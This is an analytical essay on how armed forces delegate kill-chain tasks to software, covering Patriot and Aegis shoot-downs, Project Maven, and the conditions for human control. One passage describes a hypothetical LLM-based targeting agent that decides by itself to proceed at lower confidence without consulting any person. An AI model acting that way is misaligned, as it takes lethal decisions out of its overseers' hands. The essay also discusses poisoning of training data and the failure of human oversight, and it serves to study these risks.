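# Which military functions are handed to AI first, and what that does to human control

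## The steps of a military attack and what human control of them requires

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces use for work that once took a person's eyes or judgement. It sorts drone video, ranks possible targets, drafts plans and supply orders, and in some weapons picks out a target and steers the weapon onto it. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates decision-support systems, programs that process data to help someone decide, to the 1970s, and notes that weapons able to select and attack targets by themselves have also existed for decades. Machine learning, in which developers train software on large numbers of examples instead of writing out its rules, is newer. It has made software useful for reading images, and more recently text, in quantities too large for any staff of analysts to get through.

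Armies have delegated such tasks unevenly. Delegation here means letting a machine do all or part of a task that a person did before. The cases that follow raise two questions: which tasks went to machines first, and whether the people left in charge could still tell that a system was wrong and stop it. Answering them requires a description of how an attack works and a standard for what counts as control.

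### Following one target

The steps of an attack, which soldiers call the kill chain, are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2000) traces the list to an October 1996 speech by General Ronald Fogleman, then chief of staff of the US Air Force. He predicted that forces would soon be able to find, fix or track, and target anything moving on the Earth's surface. The last two steps, engage and assess, were added later.

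The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* describes two procedures with essentially the same steps. Deliberate targeting is for targets known in advance and plans three or four days ahead. Dynamic targeting is faster and is for targets found too late to be included in the day's flying orders, such as a lorry with a rocket launcher on its bed, newly discovered under trees at the edge of a village.

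To find the lorry, commanders set priorities and staff plan where to point drones and satellites. Before AI, an analyst then watched the video for anything of interest. Computer vision, software that detects and labels objects in images and video, can now do much of the watching. It draws a box round anything resembling a launcher, and a person looks at the boxes. At this stage the lorry is only a candidate for a closer look.

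To fix the object, staff turn more sensors on it to establish exactly where it is and what it is, since it might be a timber lorry. Analysts used to compare imagery with intercepted radio traffic and reports from the ground, and if the nearest drone was busy, an officer had to decide whether to divert it. Data-fusion software now merges these feeds. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (Davidovic, 2026) gives the example of Lattice, a command system from the US company Anduril, which combines many sensors into one picture, ranks what it shows by importance and can recommend sending a drone for another look.

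The lorry then drives off, and a camera operator tracks it. If the operator loses it, someone has to fix its position again, and may have to find it again first. Software can follow a moving object from frame to frame without tiring.

The target step can be the slowest. Staff check the lorry against the no-strike list, the rules of engagement and the law of war, estimate what the blast would do to the village, choose a suitable weapon and get approval. Software can rank the lorry against other targets and suggest the battery or aircraft best placed to hit it. It can also do target nomination, which means proposing a person, building or object for attack.

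To engage a target, someone confirms that it is hostile and sends an order, which the weapon's operator has to receive and understand. Some of this is now automatic. The Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, is the Pentagon's main AI-supported software for intelligence and targeting. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes how Maven passes target data and fire orders to artillery units once a person has approved them. Some drones carry terminal guidance, onboard software that steers them to a chosen target over the last stretch of flight. After the strike, analysts assess the damage from new imagery and recommend whether to strike again. Software can also gather and compare their reports.

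People could run this chain quickly before modern AI. *It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017) recounts a strike in Baghdad on 7 April 2003. At about 2 p.m., someone reported that Saddam Hussein was in a particular neighbourhood. A B-1 bomber changed course at 2:48 and had bombed the site by 3 p.m. Saddam survived, and US troops captured him that December. The sighting was wrong or out of date, and carrying out the later steps quickly did not correct it.

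According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *What is the kill chain*, when soldiers coordinate by hand, artillery takes 15 to 20 minutes or more to open fire after an observer detects a target. The ministry holds that AI mainly shortens each stage and replaces none. Jones and Kinsella (2026), in *Iran war shows how AI speeds up military 'kill chains'*, likewise describe AI as the latest in a long line of technologies that armed forces adopted for speed. Even so, when a stage shrinks from minutes to seconds, the person in it has a different job. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, made the broader point that automation changes what people do and does not merely replace them.

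The six steps are also rather broad. *Mapping Artificial Intelligence to the Naval Tactical Kill Chain* (Johnson, Green and colleagues, 2023) splits them into 28 functions. The fix step alone has seven, including classifying the object, locating it and validating the detection. A navy could automate classification and keep a sailor on validation, but "AI in the fix step" would not specify which function was automated. The paper adds that functions with more decision risk often need a human user, so delegation would probably start with the lower-risk ones.

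### The work around the chain

Most military work consists of tasks other than attacking, such as writing intelligence summaries, planning operations, moving fuel and ammunition, repairing aircraft and filling in forms. AI has spread through all of this work. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* reports more than 200 uses and 55 AI models at various stages of deployment in the US Defense Logistics Agency alone.

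Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco examine two such jobs. The first is ordering artillery ammunition. Units report their stocks and expected needs up to 72 hours ahead, in reports that have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate, and planners then prepare the order manually. Software that already holds the list of coming targets could keep a draft order up to date for a commander to send. The second job is producing the air tasking order, the daily document that assigns aircraft, weapons, tankers, call signs and radio frequencies. This takes about 72 hours. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think software is well suited to allocating aircraft, which resembles the scheduling parcel companies do every day, but poorly suited to choosing the weapon for each target, which they would leave to experienced people.

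Mistakes in this kind of paperwork can kill people. Planners have kept multiple copies of target lists in spreadsheets and slides, so a building that one headquarters has moved to the no-strike list may stay on the strike list in an old copy elsewhere. A single shared database would probably make that error less common, but any wrong entry would then reach everyone who uses it.

### Four degrees of delegation

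*How much* an army hands over at any step varies as well. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) describes a range that runs from systems offering options, which a person accepts or rejects, to systems acting without real-time authorisation. Four degrees along such a range, with one added at the bottom, are enough to sort the military cases:

- The machine filters what people see. Software goes through a night of drone video and shows the analyst six clips, one of them of the lorry.
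- The machine recommends. The lorry appears at the top of a list, with a suggested battery to fire at it.
- The machine acts unless someone stops it. The lorry has launched its rockets, and a defensive system will shoot at them in a few seconds unless its operator intervenes.
- The machine acts alone. A drone with no radio link searches an area, selects the lorry and dives on it.

Filtering may be the mildest of these functions, depending on what follows it. An officer can reject a recommendation but can't consider footage that was never shown. Davidovic argues that data fusion and intelligence analysis are often the main reason one target is hit and another is not. Wood and colleagues see a larger step between processing intelligence and nominating targets, because nomination lets people offload the decision about who may die, though they grant that both kinds of system can make the same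 mistake with the same severity. How much filtering matters depends on whether someone later examines the evidence afresh. If so, a person still decides who may die, but if that person has only the filtered information, much of the decision has already been made.

These arrangements are usually described in terms of a loop. When a machine filters or recommends, a human is "in the loop", and nothing happens until a person approves it. When a machine acts unless stopped, a human is "on the loop", watching and able to stop it. When a machine acts alone, humans are "out of the loop", and nobody is in a position to intervene.

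These labels normally describe only the moment the weapon is released, and they don't indicate how much the person knew at that moment. Ukraine's defence ministry states that a human makes the final decision to engage. The US admiral Brad Cooper wrote in March 2026 that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot. Both statements could be true of an officer approving a list that software had compiled from evidence that software had selected.

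A decision-support system sorts, ranks or recommends but does not itself release a weapon, whereas an autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Maven is a decision-support system even when it transmits fire orders, because a person has approved them. Wood and colleagues expect the two kinds of system to fail differently. With the narrower autonomous weapons, they worry mainly about whether the weapons are reliable and predictable. With decision support, they also worry that people will stop judging for themselves.

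With some products, the degree of delegation changes during use. The Ukrainian firm TAF Drones offers a module that lets a drone complete its attack after jamming has cut the radio link, so the pilot is in the loop only until then. Likewise, the American Patriot and Aegis air-defence systems fire automatically only when their operators have switched on that mode. It is therefore safer to assign a degree of delegation to a task at a given moment than to a piece of equipment.

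### Noticing and overriding

Human control requires both noticing and overriding. Noticing is the ability to tell that the system is wrong or is doing something unintended, and overriding is the ability to stop, reverse or withdraw it in time. A person may have one without the other. For example, a pilot may see that a drone is heading for a timber lorry by mistake but have no link to call it off, or an officer may have a working veto but not notice that the system is wrong.

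In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) drew on psychology, law, philosophy and computer science to define when human oversight of an AI system is effective. The overseer needs causal power over the system or its effects, enough knowledge of the situation ("epistemic access"), self-control and fitting intentions. They offer this as a conceptual proposal, accept that other definitions are possible, and did not write it for war. The four conditions below adapt their definition for comparing the military cases that follow, and no army or treaty uses the list in this form.

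1. Information that does not come from the system itself.
2. Enough time to use that information.
3. A working means to stop the system.
4. The staff, and the authority, to use it.

The first condition is a stricter version of epistemic access. An officer who checks the label "launcher" against a map drawn by the same software has no independent confirmation of it. A patrol within sight of the village would provide that, as would a second sensor that feeds a different analyst. Raw video provides some confirmation if somebody watches more than the clip the software chose. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that staff may drop their own cross-checks because they believe the system "already cross-checks everything".

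Time should count as a separate requirement for human control of an attack, though Sterz and colleagues do not list it as one. According to the U.S. Air Force's targeting doctrine, a compressed decision cycle brings more risk because staff have less time to coordinate, and this has to be weighed against the risk of losing the target. An hour that software saves on drafting a plan can be used to review the plan or to strike an hour sooner. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco mention both uses, and they list the risk that leaders impressed by the speed will underestimate how much time and how many people the remaining judgements need.

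Sterz and colleagues do not count "pseudo-options" as means to stop a system. Examples are a stop button that does not work and objections from the overseer that nobody in the workplace acts on. Weapons add a further difficulty, because an overseer may be able to stop an attack at launch but lose that ability while the weapon is in flight.

The fourth condition is that the people overseeing an attack are attentive, numerous enough to check the work, and authorized to halt it. Sterz and colleagues point out that a job can be so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, and oversight then lapses even though someone is on duty. According to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 20 soldiers using Maven in 2022 did targeting work that took 2,000 people in the Iraq war of 2003. Many of the 2,000 were presumably moving data around and not checking it, so the loss of scrutiny is smaller than the ratio suggests,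 but it is unlikely to be zero. US commanders can delegate the authority to engage as far down as an aircrew. They have to delegate the authority to halt an attack equally far, or the missile could hit before a junior analyst with doubts reaches someone who can stop it.

The list leaves out fitting intentions, mostly because public records seldom show what an operator wanted. Intentions still matter, because a commander who cares chiefly about the number of strikes could meet all four conditions and never use the control they provide. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which builds on Sterz and colleagues, suggests that a well-designed job makes good intentions more likely.

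### Automation bias

Even a well-meaning person with time, information and a stop button may fail to check the machine's work. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine, and *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes two forms. In errors of commission, people follow wrong advice, as when the software labels a timber lorry a launcher and the analyst agrees. In errors of omission, people fail to act because no alert came, as when a launcher is in plain view on the video but the analyst moves on because the software hasn't marked it. Errors of omission are a natural risk when software filters what analysts see, and they are probably harder to catch afterwards because there is no bad recommendation on file.

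People also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, when they reject a machine's output in favour of their own worse judgement. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS *Vincennes*, the American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. On their account, the ship's Aegis system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew overrode it under extreme stress. The power to override a machine therefore doesn't protect anyone by itself, but it helps when the person knows something the machine has missed.

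Reliability does not eliminate automation bias and may increase it. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors of this kind with automation that was constantly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. This is a problem for armies, because an army comes to rely on a system in the kill chain after it has been right for months, and during those months its users get out of the habit of checking it.

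### Three ways to go wrong

The warning signs depend on the kind of failure. The most common kind is presumably bad data or plain error. A classifier that learned to recognise tanks from pictures of European winters may miss them in a desert, and one trained on sharp images may fail on blurred ones. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco add that classifiers can be wrong while reporting high confidence, so the confidence score on the screen is a poor warning of error. Errors can also pass from one step to the next. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, describes the AI kill chain in Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* as a series of different algorithms, each with its own flaws, feeding into one another. By the target step, a weak guess made at the find step may look like an established fact. The obvious remedy is to check it against independent information, and a single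 telephone call may be enough to do that.

Deception by an enemy is harder to guard against. An opponent can set up a wooden decoy launcher, paint a real launcher so that the classifier misidentifies it, or poison the data used to train the software. The system may be working as designed even when it is deceived. Checking a second source helps only if the enemy has not fooled that source too, and a good decoy fools both people and software.

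In the third kind, a model does something its operators did not intend, even though the data are sound and no enemy is involved. Davidovic examines this possibility in agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Such an agent takes an instruction in ordinary language, breaks it into smaller goals, uses sensors and other software, stores earlier results and revises its plan as it goes. Older software refers decisions to a person at thresholds that engineers set in advance, whereas an agent's own reading of the situation can determine when a person is consulted. Davidovic imagines an agent that has recorded how tree shade once changed the apparent colour of a certain vehicle. The next time, it proceeds at a lower level of confidence without consulting anyone. An officer who sees the result cannot easily tell whether the agent had good grounds or made a mistake.

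Davidovic concludes that human judgement becomes ineffectual wherever such agents fuse data for lethal attacks. People on the loop could not follow the process in real time, and any tool that followed it for them would have to do its own interpreting. Davidovic argues that the judgement people exercise when they build and test the agent doesn't solve this, because it is too far from the outcome to explain it. The conclusion seems too strong for the last step of the chain, because a lock on the weapon that only a person can open doesn't depend on a model's interpretation. It has more force for the earlier steps, where there is no single act to lock and the officer sees only the finished picture that the agent's choices produce. As of April 2026 Davidovic knew of no public evidence that Lattice runs on an agent of this kind, but the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for developing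 agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

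## Air and missile defence: automatic firing before modern AI

Armed forces automated the decision to fire in air and missile defence decades before software could interpret drone video. Missiles aimed at ships and bases can arrive too quickly for a crew to carry out the kill chain by hand, so engineers automated nearly all of its steps at once.

The clearest example is Phalanx, a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that American warships carry as a last defence against missiles. According to the US Department of Defense's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System*, the Navy tested the gun aboard the USS *Bigelow* in 1977, and production began the next year. A single mount searches for targets, detects them, evaluates the threat, tracks it, fires, judges whether it has destroyed the target and ceases fire. Phalanx engages at short range, and a missile flying near the speed of sound covers a kilometre in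 about three seconds, so a sailor who had to approve each shot would usually be too late.

Crews can still stop the gun from firing while it is in automatic mode. On the July morning in 1988 when the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, one of its two Phalanx mounts was out of order and the other was in automatic mode with "hold fire" on, according to the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

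Aegis, the cruiser's main radar and missile system, works over much longer distances. Its crew enters rules, and the computer applies them to every radar track. One rule on the *Vincennes* labelled an unidentified object "assumed enemy" if it was flying above 55,000 feet at 1,150 to 2,200 knots, which no ordinary airliner does. Aegis can also fire at threats without human authorisation, in a mode that *AEGIS Combat System (AI)*, an anonymous reference page, calls Auto Special. The same page presents the 1988 shoot-down as an autonomous weapon's error, but the official investigation found that the captain gave the order to fire.

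Commanders could accept automatic fire because the task was narrow. The machine only had to detect whether an object was approaching the ship as a missile would, not identify combatants or determine what a building was for. Few harmless objects over open sea behave that way. There was also so little warning that the alternative was often not to fire at all.

### Patriot's two modes

The US Army's Patriot missile batteries brought automatic firing into more crowded airspace. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on the system for more than 35 years. He explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that Patriot fires in semi-automatic mode only after an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it.

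One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, which the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost anything at that height would have been hostile, and in a nuclear war people would have tolerated a mistaken shot. Patriot works lower, among friendly jets and airliners, where a computer is more likely to misidentify what it is tracking. When the Army fielded Patriot in January 1984, it told crews in its guidance not to use automatic mode.

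During the Gulf War of 1991, crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles, because intercepting a ballistic missile is too complex and too fast for a person to take part in directly. Hawley heard of several near misses with friendly aircraft, but no crew shot one down, and the Army came out of the war overconfident. It kept using automatic mode while reducing its crews' experience and training. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning of trouble. A technical specialist who investigated the events of 2003 later told Hawley that the paper had predicted all of them.

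### The shoot-downs of 2003

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) gives the sequence:

1. Patriot's computer classified objects partly by their flight profile. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar transmitters, were very broad, because they had to cover the many types available worldwide. The descending Tornado met them.
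2. The crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them.
3. They sent the electronic query that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. No answer came, most likely because a power failure had disabled the Tornado's transponder without any warning in the cockpit.
4. They had about one minute to decide. They fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, and the missile killed the pilot and navigator.

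The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry thought that if the crew had delayed, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats but not how to spot false alarms.

After this, commanders wanted people to take a second look before any shot. Batteries stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. According to Hawley, radar interference then produced a track of a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. The officer either did not know or did not remember that the batteries were in automatic mode, which meant that the order allowed the first available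 launcher to fire, and it did. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker, found a US Navy F-18 instead and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because it judged that there had been enough evidence to stop the engagement after launch. Hawley considers this hindsight, because the crews in both incidents did what the Army had trained them to do. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, put more weight on the mismatch between the system and the war. Largely automatic operation would suit a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq Patriot faced nine ballistic missiles amid some 41,000 coalition flights. It also criticised the identification equipment, which had performed poorly in many earlier exercises, and the weak links between air-defence systems.

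Patriot's record looks better or worse depending on what one counts. It engaged all nine missiles, and the board judged eight of the interceptions successful and the ninth probably successful. Its radars may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, and Patriot shot down only two of those aircraft. But by Hawley's count there were 11 engagements, so nearly one in five was against a friendly aircraft. That proportion matters more to an operator, who has to judge the rare track that the computer has already classified as hostile.

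The board's remedy was more operator involvement and control, which Hawley's findings suggest is hard to achieve. After the shoot-downs, Major General Michael Vane asked how crews could be vigilant at the right moment when they faced "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answers that people are very poor at this kind of supervision. They cannot stay alert for long when nothing happens, they are slow to regain their understanding of events when something does, and they lose skills they no longer practise. Automation may therefore require more training, although armies often expect it to require less. Hawley argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

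The Army added oversight of firing decisions and taught trainees to question the computer's classifications. But as of 2017 it had not lengthened training much, it still moved people on before they became proficient, and crews still made similar mistakes in tests that departed from the script.

### The *Vincennes*, 1988

The equipment on the *Vincennes* recorded largely correct data, but the crew misread it. The cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military aircraft also used. According to the US Department of Defense, an operator querying the airliner's transponder left the query aimed at the airfield for almost 90 seconds. The query probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground, and the operator announced an F-14 fighter. The ship's computer had recorded only the airliner's own code and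 a steady climb. Shortly before the captain decided to fire, another operator began reporting, and eventually yelling, that the aircraft was descending.

Captain William Rogers had known of a possible threat for about three minutes and 40 seconds. In that time a gun jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots threw books and loose equipment off the desks. The ship launched its missiles when the airliner was ten miles away and climbing through nearly 13,000 feet. All 290 people on board died. One crew member later remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet. The aircraft passed through that height 33 seconds after the missiles hit it, as it fell towards the sea.

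Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation. Once the operator was convinced that an F-14 was attacking, he may have unconsciously distorted the data to fit. The investigators thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's information. Kahn and colleagues make the stronger claim that Aegis had identified the aircraft correctly. But Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out that Aegis could not identify aircraft types. It measured height and read codes, and people had to identify the aircraft.

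The design was also partly at fault. The large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude in real time, and Crowe recommended better displays. There may also have been a mix-up over track numbers. Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, writes that the computer had given the airliner a new number and reassigned its old one to an American jet descending towards a carrier, so when Rogers asked about the old number, the answer described the jet. However, the 1988 investigators ruled out a crossover of tracks on the data link between ships, so this explanation remains uncertain. *Machine Failing* (2024) uses both the *Vincennes* and the Patriot incidents as evidence that flawed software development contributes to military accidents.

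Human rules could be cruder than the computer's. An airliner flying at under 400 knots did not fit the Aegis rule for high, fast objects, but the regional command's written directives required ships to treat *all* tracks from Iran as "unknown assumed enemy". The general in charge of US Central Command ordered a correction afterwards.

### Fixed rules and learned ones

Engineers and officers set the rules for all of this equipment, largely as ranges of speed, height and course, rather than having it learn them from examples. The British board could therefore identify the criteria that the Tornado had met and say that they should have been tighter. An image classifier contains no such list of criteria. Its developers can retrain it, but must then test it again to find out what has changed. This difference will matter more as learned software enters air defence, as it has with some of the interceptor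 drones and gun turrets in Ukraine.

Operators are in much the same position with older software such as Patriot's as with learned classifiers. A label appears on a screen, usually without the grounds for it, and similar labels have mostly been right before, so both kinds of software invite automation bias. Hawley calls Patriot's algorithms "brittle", meaning that they handle unusual or ambiguous situations unreliably, and that description fits many learned classifiers too.

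### What a person can do in a minute

Hawley complains that officials and developers regard a system as under human control if "a warm body" is at the console. Of the four conditions for control, these crews most clearly met the requirement for a working means to stop. Patriot operators can abort a missile in flight, and the Tornado's crew would probably have lived if the battery had waited.

Independent information was much scarcer. The battery that shot down the Tornado had almost none, because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. It could reach its headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio, and it had not loaded one of the two sets of identification codes that could have revealed a friendly aircraft. In 1988 the frigate USS *Sides* did have independent information. Its commander, David Carlson, saw that the aircraft was climbing steadily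 and that there were no radar emissions from a fighter, and concluded that it was an airliner. According to Cox, Carlson assumed that the *Vincennes* had better information because its radar was better, and he did not pass on his conclusion.

The crews had the authority to hold fire, but staffing and training made them less likely to use it. On the *Vincennes*, the officer coordinating air defence had not completed the formal qualification for the post. The Patriot crews' training, as described above, encouraged them to shoot.

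Time was short, but a person can press a button within seconds. People seem unable, at least with this equipment, to learn anything within a minute that would give them a reason to press it. The evidence is skewed because inquiries examine shots that went wrong, and a successful veto may leave no public record. One partial success came in December 2024, when the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* mistook two American jets over the Red Sea for cruise missiles. It destroyed one and narrowly missed the other, but Task & Purpose reports that it also tracked a third jet and did not fire. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos*, Navy investigators found the shoot-down entirely avoidable and described a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment.

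Defenders of automatic fire reply that without it the ship or base is lost. Sojourners notes that 37 sailors died in May 1987 when the USS *Stark* did not respond to an Iraqi jet, and that the captain of the *Vincennes* knew about it. Despite the criticism of Patriot, Hawley accepts that a large salvo of ballistic missiles would overwhelm people and make a high degree of automation necessary. After the F-18 incident, the Air Force withdrew Patriot crews' authority to fire on their own, even in self-defence. Hawley thinks this took Patriot out of the fight and that it was lucky Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles.

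Defenders of automatic firing seem right about massed missile attacks. Their argument is a reason to have an automatic mode, but not to leave it on when there are many friendly aircraft and few missiles in the sky. The useful human decisions may come well before the shot. Deveraux (2026), in a monograph for the US Army War College, urges the Pentagon to define proper human judgement for the whole engagement and not to fixate on what an operator can do after activating an autonomous weapon. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) instead proposes a legal minimum of five seconds for a human decision before autonomous lethal fire, with an exemption for time-critical defences.

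Five seconds would have done little to save the Tornado, because the Patriot crew that shot it down had a minute to decide. Tighter criteria in the computer, a full set of identification codes and a flight route planned around the Patriot batteries would each have made the shot less likely. People could have arranged all three before the aircraft took off.

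## Project Maven: from sorting drone video to planning strikes

Project Maven began with a shortage of analysts during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. The US military had more airborne cameras recording than trained analysts to watch them, and some drones filmed round the clock without anyone reviewing the footage, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. The size of the military backlog isn't public, so CSIS gives a commercial comparison. In 2022 the chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar said one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. At that rate, Maxar would have needed about 31,000 analysts to keep up.

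In April 2017 the Pentagon founded Project Maven, directed by Marine colonel Drew Cukor, to apply machine learning to this problem. Engineers had automated Phalanx and Patriot because missiles left crews too little time to react, whereas Maven was meant to handle the volume of video. The programme started with only the find step, using software that scanned video and marked objects for a person to look at.

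### Why image sorting went first

Nobody was otherwise watching the video, so even a poor detector was an improvement, and the software did not have to match a good analyst.

The task also suited machine learning, which needs examples labelled with the right answer, because a person can quickly draw a box round a lorry and type "lorry". By December 2017 staff had labelled 150,000 images by hand, and the project expected to reach a million in January, according to the encyclopedia entry *Project Maven*. Nobody could have built a training set that quickly to judge whether a man on a motorcycle is a fighter, because two analysts may disagree about him and never learn who was right.

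Sorting images probably seemed harmless as well. An analyst would look at whatever the software marked, and any decision to attack would come several steps later and involve several more officers. But Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took its place. Maven's leaders had always presented it as more than a sorting tool. Cukor said that people and computers working together would "increase the ability of weapon systems to detect objects". Jack Shanahan, an Air Force lieutenant general, hoped in November 2017 that the project would spread AI across the rest of the department.

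The military put the software to use in Iraq, Syria and Somalia that December, about eight months after the project began. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) takes this date from a book on the programme by the journalist Katrina Manson. Developers had first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known American wars. Manson writes that the operational risks of a mistake were lower there, though presumably only for the programme and not for the Somalis under the drones. Carroll's remark suggests that armed forces may try out AI in a new role where few outsiders are watching, as well as where the task is easy.

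### What a reviewer never sees

The early models were weak. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), which summarises The Intercept's reporting on Manson's book, puts the first generation's detection accuracy below 30% in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times below 10%. These figures may not apply to Somalia, where the training footage came from. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that Maven was about 60% accurate, against 84% for human analysts, and fell below 30% in bad conditions. No newer figure appears to be public. CSIS writes that the wider system has improved dramatically since 2024 but gives no figure, so the published percentages are best read as describing earlier versions.

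A single percentage also doesn't distinguish false alarms from misses. Suppose a drone films 1,000 vehicles in a day, of which 100 are rocket launchers and 900 are ordinary lorries. The software draws boxes round 60 of the launchers and, by mistake, round 45 of the lorries, so an analyst has 105 boxes to check. A perfect analyst would reject all 45 lorries and pass on a list of 60 objects, all of them launchers.

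To the analyst, the system appears to be under firm human control, because a person caught every error that appeared on the screen. But the other 40 launchers are among the 895 vehicles without a box, and the analyst has no reason to look there. More care, a longer shift or a better stop button won't help the analyst find them.

If developers lower the threshold at which the software draws a box, it might find 90 of the launchers but also mark 300 lorries. An analyst with an hour to check all 390 boxes would have about nine seconds for each instead of 34, and would probably start accepting lorries as launchers. Lowering the threshold therefore reduces misses but weakens the check on false alarms, unless the army adds staff.

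An easier remedy is to have an analyst check a random sample of the vehicles the filter left unmarked. The analyst would expect to find four or five launchers among 100 unmarked vehicles, enough to show that the filter was missing many. This check roughly doubles the analyst's work, and it has to continue after the filter is in service because a filter that did well in one country may do badly in the next.

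Missed detections endanger civilians as well as the army's own troops. If the software marks people as well as vehicles and overlooks two children on a roof, staff who rely on its count will underestimate the harm a strike would do.

Whether finding 60 of 100 launchers is a good result depends on what the army did before. An analyst who recognised 84% of launchers would find 84, but would have to look at all 1,000 vehicles. If no analyst was free, the army would find none. Maven was a gain for footage that nobody watched. The danger is that a force that installs the filter also stops watching footage it used to watch.

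### The vehicle outside Barisha

One night in October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of the American surveillance was aimed at the compound. About 300 metres away, Barakat and two friends were on their way home from work at an olive press. According to Shabibi, who again draws on Manson, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed the two friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat told NPR that it blew off his right arm and partly disabled his left hand. The US military rejected his claim of harm. It opened a second review after NPR investigated, but has never released the results.

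The image recognition worked, in that the software found a vehicle that people had missed. If the passengers had been fighters coming to al-Baghdadi's aid, the detection might have saved American lives. But the vehicle became a target because of a judgement about who was inside and what they intended, and there is no public evidence that that judgement came from Maven. Shabibi's description of the strike as an "AI-powered attack" therefore seems too strong.

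The software did, however, draw the vehicle to the attention of a commander who had little time and most of his cameras pointed elsewhere. It isn't publicly known whether anyone had a second source of information about the men inside. Checking a label can catch an error, such as a timber lorry marked "launcher", but it would not have helped here because the software had correctly labelled the vehicle as a vehicle.

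### Somalia before and after Maven

Barisha is a single case, and the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes involved AI. In November 2026 Shabibi tried to get round this with a before-and-after comparison for Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm. The Intercept published the same study as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. Maven reached Baledogle airbase in Somalia in December 2017, so the study compares Airwars' records for the two years before that month with those for the two years after. Bot Mutiny gives the counts, from which the deaths per strike follow:

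| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

The minimum death toll more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. By this estimate, the additional strikes account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and a higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19. The higher toll per strike is the less certain part. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and a little over one in five of 153 is a little over 30, numbers small enough that chance alone could produce the difference.

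The records are about as good as outsiders can make them. *Appendix A* (2023), a data note for a paper on US strikes in Somalia, lists Airwars's sources as American and Somali news media, military statements, Amnesty, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, replies to freedom-of-information requests and Somali Twitter. After excluding unsubstantiated claims, the note counts 329 likely US airstrikes on al-Shabaab or al-Qaeda, of which US Africa Command had acknowledged 245. The Intercept (2020) reports that Airwars rates a claim of civilian harm "fair" when at least two credible sources support it and the US military probably or certainly carried out a strike. By early 2020 Airwars had identified 61 events with alleged civilian harm since 2007, about half of them rated "fair" or confirmed by the military. A count based on such reports can rise because more civilians die or because more people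 report deaths, and the study's figures alone can't show which happened.

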